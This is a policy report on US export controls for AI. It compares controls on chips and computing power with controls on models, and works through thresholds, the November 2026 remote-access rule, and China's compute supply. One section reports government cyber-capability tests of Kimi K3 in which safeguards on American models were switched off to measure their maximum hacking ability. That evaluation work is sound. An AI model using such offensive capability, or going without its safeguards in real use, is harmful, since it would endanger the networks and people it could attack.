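# Export Controls on Generative AI: Should They Attach to Chips and Computing Power or to the Models Themselves?

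## What can an export control cover in a generative AI product?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material on request. Chatbots are its best-known form. An export control is a legal rule that requires a government license before a listed item, or any item for a listed use or user, goes to a foreign place or person. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep advanced AI away from China and some other countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the controls spread in stages. They began with the chips that AI runs on and the machines that make those chips. In January 2025 the government wrote a rule, which it never enforced, for the files that make up a trained model. In June 2026 it required a license for foreign use of two models from the American developer Anthropic. Lawyers, officials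 and researchers still disagree about which of these a government should control, and above all about whether to control the hardware or the model.

### How American export law works

Three US departments restrict trade for security reasons. The Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department handles "dual-use" items, which have civilian uses as well as military, terrorist or police ones (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). AI falls mostly to Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

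The law applies to items, which the U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) defines as commodities, software or technology. A chip is a commodity. "Technology" here means only information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as the process recipe of a chip factory. The definition does not mention services, which matters when the product is a chatbot that is never shipped to its users.

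Shipping a server full of AI chips from Texas to Malaysia is an export, and sending it on from Malaysia to China is a reexport. If the Malaysian buyer gives the server to another Malaysian company or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. All three can require an American license. Emailing software or technology abroad is also an export, because the statute covers transmission "in any manner".

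An export can also happen without anything leaving the United States. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A foreign person is anyone who is not a U.S. citizen, a permanent resident or a member of a few protected groups such as refugees. The standard case is an engineer on a work visa who reads controlled chip designs in California. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) leaves object code, the machine-readable form of a program, out of the deemed-export rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or learns it through speech or writing.

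Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item's entry on the Commerce Control List, the destination and any exceptions. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For example, 3A090 covers advanced chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. If a license is required, BIS decides the application under a stated policy, which can matter more than the requirement itself. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS nearly always refuses. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau, which changed sellers' chances of getting a license even though the chips stayed on the list.

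Items that are not on the list can still require a license. An end-use control requires a license depending on what an item is for or who will have it, and Cremean notes that it can apply to American items that no ECCN describes. BIS can also notify one company that a particular transaction now needs a license. Congress provided for these notices, which practitioners call "is informed" letters, in the 2018 act. BIS can send one without public rulemaking, and it used one against Anthropic in June 2026.

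The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to items that foreign companies make with American technology, software or equipment. Factories outside the United States make most advanced chips, so a control on American goods alone would not cover them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how BIS applied the rule to two Chinese developers of advanced chips. BIS put the developers and their subsidiaries on its Entity List of restricted foreign parties, and chip factories producing for them then needed a BIS license before they could deliver the chips.

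In the act's statement of policy, Congress warns that controls by one country on items "widely available from foreign sources generally are less effective". It also directs Commerce to set up a process for checking whether enough of a comparable foreign item exists to make a control ineffective. Congress wrote this check with goods in mind, but it can reasonably be applied to every part of an AI product.

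### What lies behind one answer

Suppose an accountant in Nairobi asks a chatbot to explain a tax rule. Her question travels to a data center in Virginia, where the model computes a reply and sends back a few kilobytes of text. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a customer in her position never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. But many things had to exist before she could get her answer, and several of them crossed borders.

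| Layer | What crosses a border | Counting | Copying | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | Machines, on their way to chip factories | Easy: few makers, very large machines | Takes years of engineering | No, though the machines need the maker's parts and service |
| Chips | Finished chips and servers, on their way to data centers | Easy at the point of sale | Needs an advanced factory | No |
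| Computing power | Nothing here; with rented computing, a foreign customer's programs and data come in and results go out | Easy for the data center's operator | Impossible: it takes more chips | Yes: the operator can close the account |
| Know-how | People, papers, conversations | Hardly possible | Cheap for a skilled person | No |
| Training run | Nothing, if it happens at home | Approximate, in arithmetic operations | Possible with enough chips, data and know-how | Only while it is still running |
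| Weights | Nothing, while the developer keeps them at home; otherwise a file | Hard once copies exist | Nearly free | No, once a copy is out |
| Hosted service | Questions in, answers out | Easy, in accounts and requests | Indirect and partial, through distillation | Yes, within hours |
| Output | The text of the answer | Easy by volume, hard by meaning | Free | No |

Hardware looks easiest for a regulator to control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what American policy covers, which includes chips above set performance thresholds and chipmaking equipment, notably the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for printing the finest circuits. Because chips can be counted, unlike know-how, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also ration them. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a seller may ship to China and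 Macau at most half as many of a given chip as it ships for use in the United States. Controls are harder to enforce after delivery. The paper points out that they depend on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after the sale, notice when it passes through a third country, and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power, but the controls don't provide any of these abilities.

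Computing power is the calculation that chips perform over time, and a model needs it for both training and inference. Training is the long calculation in which a model learns from data. The January 2025 rule on weights set its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations during training. A single chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips would need nearly four months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions. Each answer takes far less computing power than training, but inference continues for as long as the model has customers. A shortage of chips can therefore limit a developer's ability to train models, serve customers, or both.

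Training a model produces its weights, the numbers it has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Weights are much easier to store than to produce. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, which would fit on a single hard drive at one byte each. Moonshot published Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Anthropic and most other leading American developers keep their models' weights private, so their models are called closed-weight. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, which makes publication close to irreversible.

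With a hosted service, the weights stay on the provider's servers, and the provider can cut off a customer at any time. Reddie (2026) describes the legal puzzle in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*: "What crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology." A customer can still copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. This takes many questions, so a single query does not give the customer a usable copy.

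### Three businesses

The chain in the table supports three separate businesses. A developer designs and trains a model. A computing provider owns chips in data centers and rents them to customers, who use them to train or run their own models. A host runs a finished model and sells access to it, so the customer handles neither chips nor weights. Google does all three, but a company can do one without the others.

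Chinese models show most clearly that the developer of a model, the company that hosts it and the owner of the chips can be different businesses. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Once a Chinese developer has published its weights, a company in Singapore or Virginia can run the model on American chips and sell access to it. A chip control that slows the developer's training does not restrict that host. A Chinese developer that cannot import chips may also rent them in a data center in a third country, where the chips arrived lawfully. BIS (2026) gave that route as the reason for its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips. A claim that a control "works" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which business the control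 is meant to restrain.

### Hardware or model

Congress had bills for both approaches before it in 2024. According to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, the Remote Access Security Act would have extended export law to the remote use of controlled chips, and the ENFORCE Act would have given BIS the power to license exports of AI systems themselves.

One argument for controlling physical inputs is that few companies can make the chips or the tools to produce them. A government can also measure computing power and tie it to supply chains and licenses, as even *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of the approach, accepts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that border controls can stop a dangerous build-up of computing power before anyone trains a model with it. Controls on software have a poorer record. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption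 in the 1990s, and Woodward and Rogoyski recount how the restrictions failed as the knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source code. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) places downloadable models closer to encryption than to uranium centrifuges, and so would move governance to the hardware. Cremean also expects many controls on AI software to be ineffective, though she sees only limited benefit in hardware controls. The usual objection to hardware controls is that better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips each year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) replies that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the leaders stay ahead and can use their lead to build defenses. The leaders probably would stay ahead, but a country well behind them might still be able to do serious harm, and the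 defenses might not arrive in time.

The case for controlling the model is that the danger and the commercial value both lie there. The same chip can forecast the weather or train a system that breaks into computer networks, and a rule about chips covers both uses alike. *The LLM Mirage* faults American policy for defining advanced AI by training operations, cluster size and chip performance rather than by what systems do in real operations. The government's legal argument, as Loveless presents it in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that export controls have always covered intangible software and technology, and that a leading AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. A control on a hosted model can also take effect immediately, while chips sold last year go on running. In principle, it can be narrow too. American Action Forum suggested blocking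 foreign access to the underlying models but not to the everyday applications that companies build on them. However, a customer who loses an American model may find an adequate foreign one, a difficulty Congress recognized in the statute, and if that model's weights are open, the customer can download it.

Controlling "the model" can mean controlling its weights, its abilities or its outputs. The weights are a file, and a rule can list a file much as it lists a chip design. The January 2025 rule listed weights under ECCN 4E091, which BIS formally removed in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Abilities are what the model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software, and somebody has to test for them before a rule can refer to them. Outputs are particular answers, and one that explained how to make a controlled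 item might count as "technology" in its own right, a theory that Harvard Law Review credits to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. A control on weights would not affect the accountant in Nairobi, since she never receives any. A control on outputs would not restrict a paragraph about tax. A control on abilities could cut her off from the whole service because of what the same model might do for somebody else.

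## How do controls on chips reach the training and running of models?

Without mentioning any particular model, American chip controls limit how much computing power a foreign developer can buy and, since November 2026, how much it can rent in other countries. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to China, and a year later it extended the requirement to purchases that Chinese companies make in third countries. The 2026 rule covers data centers in those countries that rent chips to Chinese companies.

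### Which chips need a license

BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) traces the controls to a rule of October 7, 2022, which covered the chips of entry 3A090 and the computers of entry 4A090. Neither entry names products. A chip belongs to 3A090 if it is fast enough, and the measure of speed is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

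A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Most of a model's arithmetic consists of this step, which counts as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Manufacturers' advertised speeds usually count both operations already, so one can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length without doubling it first.

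Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the product stays the same. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the entry, and the H100 has more than three times that. Smaller chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 can also qualify if their performance per square millimeter of silicon is high enough. Without that second test, a buyer could replace one big chip with several small ones.

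BIS added the second test, for density, in October 2023. The original 2022 rule combined the 4,800 figure with a minimum speed for the links between chips, and Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links. BIS then replaced the link speed criterion with the density test. SIA (2024), the American chipmakers' trade association, described the change as a refinement of the 2022 rule that also responded to public comments. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,370 and again fell just below the thresholds. Because the thresholds are published, chip designers know exactly what they may sell, and Nvidia has twice designed chips to stay within them.

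Since January 2026, BIS has also used TPP to decide which listed chips may go to China under license. It now reviews applications case by case, rather than presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the H100's processor and faster memory, meets both limits. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, exceeds the TPP limit, at about 36,000. Besides the cap on volume, the license conditions require a buyer in China to screen its own users to prevent unauthorized remote access, and an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States (Federal Register, 2026). BIS was therefore already trying to control who used chips remotely, though only for chips inside China.

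### Chips made and resold abroad

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it, and another company may build it into a server in Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule brings the chip under American law even if it never enters the United States. The rule's version for advanced chips applies regardless of destination, and Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept this worldwide scope in November 2026 when it repealed most of the surrounding January 2025 framework.

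A factory that makes chips for other companies may not know how fast a finished chip will be or who will use it. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers, unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's ultimate parent company, is from a country subject to a license requirement.

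By 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a license to buy H100s, just as its parent in Beijing did. But a Singaporean company could buy the same chips and rent them to the subsidiary.

### Renting before November 2026

This worked because renting out remote access to a computer does not involve shipping it. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that American controls therefore did not stop data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips would require a license.

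BIS first tried to narrow the gap with guidance. In May 2025, when it announced it would not enforce the January 2025 framework, it warned companies about training models for Chinese customers. According to Masuda Funai's *Beyond the Chip* (2025), an American provider of rented computing could need a license if it had "knowledge" that a customer would use the service to train models for parties in restricted countries. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that such use is highly probable, so a provider cannot protect itself by not asking.

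The guidance was narrow because it relied on older end-use controls, which restrict support for weapons of mass destruction and for military intelligence. If a data center in Johor rented 10,000 chips to a Chinese retailer that was training a shopping assistant, the data center's owner could fairly argue that no license was necessary, since nothing pointed to a weapon or an intelligence service. The guidance also concerned training, whereas many providers were running finished models for their customers.

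It is now disputed whether every such deployment was lawful. In the preamble to its November 2026 rule, BIS made claims about the legal status of earlier data centers with remote Chinese customers, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable".

### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 as an interim final rule, which binds companies immediately while the public can still comment. BIS attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule does not use the term "AI chips" because a presidential order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage.

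The central provision is section 744.24 of the regulations. A company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips within a foreign country if it knows that they will go into a data center that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The provision covers chips and computers under 3A090 and 4A090, with related software and technology, but not memory chips sold separately. It also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

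The license requirement still applies to the movement or transfer of chips, and the remote customer is the reason for it. BIS could thus extend its control without withdrawing the 2009 opinion. News coverage often oversimplified the rule. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), for example, describes it as treating remote access as an export.

An operator in Osaka with 5,000 H100s can rent 700 of them (about 11.1 million TPP) to a company from Shanghai without a license under section 744.24. Renting the customer 100 more would raise the total to about 12.6 million, and the operator would then need a license. This is true even if it bought all the chips lawfully and none of them will leave the building, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer. The same rule applies to a company that acquired the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

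Section 744.24 also affects the operator's next purchase, because it applies to chips that will go into a data center that serves such customers above the threshold. Read literally, it covers new chips intended for a Japanese bank if they will sit in the same data center. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power that serves customers from D:5 countries or Macau separate from the rest.

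If the operator rents the Shanghai company another 400 chips in Sapporo, these may count towards the total, because the threshold applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as one system. BIS's wording leaves some doubt about whether an operator with ten small Chinese customers should count them separately or together. The preamble describes computing power supplied to "an entity", while the summary refers to "companies". Morrison Foerster recommends that companies address the threshold and the method of aggregation in their comments to BIS, which are due by January 19, 2027.

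Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", an unusual penalty but a serious one for a data center that needs new chips every few years. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule does not ban renting to Chinese companies.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for viewers, are exempt because BIS judged that they do not pose the same threat. The exemption matters in Southeast Asia, where Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, found that people in the data center industry expected uneven effects, since Malaysia also hosts computing for social media and online shopping. The exemption is also hard to verify. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app Douyin, both trains large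 language models and recommends videos, and it can use the same chips for either. A data center operator would have to know which job its customer was running throughout the contract.

### What 12,000,000 TPP allows

The threshold equals about 760 H100s, 760 H200s or 330 B200s. How much training could a Chinese developer do with that many chips, without anyone needing a license under section 744.24?

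The calculation is the same for any type of chip. Dividing a total processing performance of 12,000,000 by a bit length of 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. Training runs never reach this full speed, because chips sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish their work. At 40% utilization, which is reasonable for a well-run cluster, the chips would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 2.3 × 10^24 over 90 days (7.8 million seconds). At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in the January 2025 rule on weights, would take about ten and a half years.

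These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic, chips that never fail and a developer that runs no side experiments. Training with 8-bit numbers, which several developers now do for much of the work, would double the chips' output and cut the training time from ten years to about five. Lower utilization would lengthen it. No plausible assumptions bring the time below a few years, and by then the model would be obsolete. To finish 10^26 operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s, about 43 times the threshold.

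Still, 2.3 × 10^24 operations is a substantial amount of computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. V3 was released in December 2024 and was among the best open-weight models of its time. A cluster of 760 H800s would have needed about five months to train it. The threshold therefore keeps a developer far from the largest training runs but allows it to train a model that would have been near the frontier two years earlier. It also allows the developer to adapt an existing model to a new task, which takes a small fraction of the original computation.

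To serve customers, a cluster must hold at least one copy of the model in memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so at one byte each, a copy needs at least 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A cluster below the threshold can hold about 20 copies, or fewer after allowing for working memory. Speed depends on how many weights a model uses for each token, the word fragment in which models read and write. A model that uses 50 billion weights per token needs about 10^11 operations for each one. Answering questions uses chips less efficiently than training does. At an assumed 10% utilization, the cluster produces 750,000 tokens a second, or about 65 billion a day.

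If demand is even around the clock, that is enough for 6.5 million people who need an average of 10,000 tokens a day, or for 1,300 programmers whose automated agents each use 50 million. A developer could run a modest chatbot business abroad without a license, but could hardly run a large agent business.

According to AIAIAI.FYI, the research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and run finished models overseas. The arithmetic makes that plausible, especially for developers that can get licensed H200s in China. That outcome would be at odds with the rule's stated purpose of hindering training.

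### Splitting, screening and the choice of countries

Renting 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites to stay under the threshold would not help much with a large training run. A developer would need at least 43 sites to finish 10^26 operations in three months, and chips that train one model together must exchange results constantly. Data centers that work together this closely would probably count as linked, since the definition includes digital links. It is less clear whether sites would count as linked if a customer rented them separately and connected them with its own software, using training methods designed for slow connections. Each operator might see only a tenant with 700 chips and heavy internet traffic.

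The work of serving customers splits well across sites because each site can hold its own copy of the model and answer its share of the questions independently. The same is true of one growing part of training, in which a model produces large numbers of practice answers for a program to grade. To limit these uses, BIS would have to count the total computing power a customer rents across operators, and no single operator has that information.

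Others object to the work the rule creates. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that companies must now know who ultimately uses the computing capacity as well as who buys the equipment. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centers with customers in the listed countries must identify their end users. BIS also expects data centers, chip factories and exporters to investigate indirect ownership, which can mean tracing a Singaporean company's owners through several holding companies.

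The burden is real but falls on few transactions. At two dollars per chip-hour, a customer with 760 H100s pays about 13 million dollars a year, and an operator ordinarily investigates a customer of that size before signing a contract. Customers who rent through resellers are harder to investigate. A company that rents thousands of chips and sublets them by the hour may have hundreds of customers, and the operator who owns the chips has to rely on the reseller's records. The company that sold the operator the chips is even further removed from those customers.

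The second part of the November rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips might end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt. They must still file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Commerce can add more countries, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties.

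Bureaucracy Times objects that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for its choice. Shortly before the rule appeared, *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) cited a report that the list would have seven countries, including Norway and South Africa, but the final list omitted both. The economic stakes are large for the countries that remained. Mustaffa reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A Malaysian company must now also wait for a license to import chips that an American competitor in the same town can import without one.

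In BIS's defense, section 744.24 applies worldwide, so a Chinese company gains nothing by renting computing power in Oslo instead of Johor. The list of five countries is aimed at the physical disappearance of chips, and BIS has to be selective there unless it wants to license every shipment in the world. BIS is harder to defend on the evidence. Investigators may have good reasons to keep their files closed, but a government that asks five countries to accept slower investment could publish at least a summary.

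### Data centers inside the United States

The new control does not cover data centers in the United States, although BIS describes it as applying to data centers "wherever located". A license is required only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and selling chips to a data center in Virginia is none of these. Elsewhere in the preamble, BIS refers to "overseas" and "foreign" data centers. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, also reports that the rule does not cover data centers in the United States.

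Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that such data centers provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance appears to account for most of this share. The center estimates ByteDance's American rentals at the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. If these are B200s, the central estimate is about 180 times the threshold that applies abroad. Under the assumptions above, that many chips working as one cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

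Some of these chips may never train a Chinese model, since ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business. Security is another reason to prefer that Chinese companies rent chips in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment, which Rogelberg cites, thinks most of them have avoided renting there because Washington can gather intelligence more easily within its own borders. American providers can also close an account when their government asks, and the May 2025 guidance on training still applies to them.

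The inconsistency remains. BIS justified the rule by saying that remote use should face restrictions in line with those on physical shipment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between the two. If that is right, the location of the data center should not matter much either. Controlling domestic rentals would probably require a new law, such as the Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House of Representatives.

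### Access to a finished model

The November rule covers running models as well as training them, because BIS counts the computing power a customer receives for any use except recommendation. But the rule applies only when that computing power is supplied to, or used on behalf of, a company from one of the listed places. The following cases all involve more than 760 H100s or their equivalent.

| Arrangement | License under section 744.24? |
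|---|---|
| A Chinese developer trains a model on rented chips in Japan | Yes |
| The same developer uses those chips to run its chatbot for customers in Kenya | Yes |
| A Japanese company downloads the developer's published weights and sells access to customers in Kenya | No |
| A Chinese developer trains a model on rented chips in Virginia | No |
| An American developer sells answers from its own model, running in Virginia, to a company in Shanghai | No |

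In the second and third cases, the Kenyan customers might use the same model on the same kind of chip and notice no difference. Whether a license is required depends on which company obtains the computing power. A developer that leaves the hosting to others avoids the requirement but gives up most of the revenue.

In the fifth case, unlike the others, the model itself is American. The customer in Shanghai receives the product of American chips, weights and know-how, and section 744.24 does not apply to the sale. The answer would be slightly less clear if the service ran from a data center in Japan. BIS wrote of "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and a Chinese company that bought a dedicated share of the host's machines, enough to occupy 760 H100s, would look much like a tenant. Ordinary customers who pay by the question use far too little computing power to raise this issue.

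## Have chip controls limited what Chinese developers can build and sell?

At the end of 2025, the American company OpenAI alone was using almost as much computing power for AI as all of China had within its borders. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same speed. Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI business 0.6 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives no figures for individual Chinese developers, but its work on smuggling implies roughly 2 million for the whole country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.7 to 2.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies rent from Western providers.

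Some of this gap would exist without export controls, since Chinese developers have less AI income to spend on chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But the biggest Chinese companies are not short of money. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that ByteDance recently signed a seven-billion-dollar contract for memory chips from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. ByteDance could presumably afford many more Nvidia chips than it can legally import.

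### Training and serving with fewer chips

Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) summarizes a transcript, leaked in July, in which DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in May 2026 that computing power was the one thing keeping China's best laboratories from catching up with American ones. Fortune (2026) reports that Bloomberg had not verified the text, but also that DeepSeek paused its next round of fundraising, partly because the publicity frustrated Liang. The pause suggests that the transcript is at least close to what he said. Liang was raising money at the time, and a shortage of chips is a convenient explanation to give investors. Still, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) had described similar caution in January.

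Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham checked this four-to-one ratio and found that it holds for serving customers but not for training. Serving a model consists largely of moving its weights through memory, which Huawei's chips do fairly well, so three to five of them can replace one Nvidia GB300. Training requires more calculation and constant exchange of results between chips, so replacing one GB300 takes eight to ten Huawei chips.

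With 16,000 Huawei chips, DeepSeek could probably process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if customers mostly used V4 Flash, its smaller model, but only 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if they all used the larger V4 Pro. Cunningham estimates daily demand at 3 to 10 trillion tokens, not counting the free chatbot. DeepSeek can therefore serve its paying customers on these chips alone if most of them accept the smaller model. A developer in this position may train an excellent model but lack the chips to sell it widely.

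Chinese developers can also train large models on Chinese chips. Meituan, a food delivery company, said it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham finds the claim plausible and estimates that the final training run would have taken about 33 days. But LongCat performs only about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper models. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

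Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is a much stronger model than LongCat. A common way to estimate the arithmetic in a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training data

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it trained the model on, but if it was 35 trillion, as for LongCat, the formula gives about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. (Cunningham's figure is slightly higher, at 2.4 × 10^25.) At 40% utilization, between 7,000 and 8,000 H100s could do that many operations in 90 days.

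This is less than half a percent of the computing power in China, so the controls do not prevent such a run. They are more likely to limit the research that leads up to it and the developer's ability to serve customers. Researchers test many designs on smaller models first, and Cunningham thinks the final run may account for a fifth or less of what a developer spends on a new model. Developers also need chips to serve customers at the same time. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and a Chinese developer with far fewer chips has to make harder choices between the two.

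### The Kimi K3 assessment

Two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared Kimi K3 with its American rivals at hacking, an ability that worries governments more than most. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, a week after the model's release.

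Their first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to "arbitrary code execution", which lets an attacker take over the target. In the second test, The Last Ones, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens each.

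| Result | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June 2026) | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model reached arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

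The Decoder reported that the American models averaged more than double Kimi K3's score on ExploitBench. But the institutes switched off the safeguards around the American models to measure their maximum capability. Ordinary customers get versions that refuse many such requests, while Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. For a criminal choosing a tool, the practical gap may therefore be smaller than the one in the table. The simulated network was also an easy target because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

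Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the assessment that the gap is real but narrowing. The existence of a gap is well supported, but showing that it is narrowing requires measurements over time, which a single assessment cannot provide. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides some by measuring how long after a closed model of similar ability each open-weight model came out. The lag was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026.

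AISI warns that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large advances that two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3 did not reach arbitrary code execution even once, which suggests that it had not matched those advances by July.

Estimates for general ability vary just as much. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across five subject areas. DeepSeek's technical paper gives a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). CFR thinks the gap may be widening because American companies now use AI to speed up their research. If so, computing power would matter more than it used to, since automated research also needs chips.

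### Smuggling and the Nvidia affair

Many of the chips in China arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or a third of the country's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, close to Epoch's estimate of 169,000 for that year.

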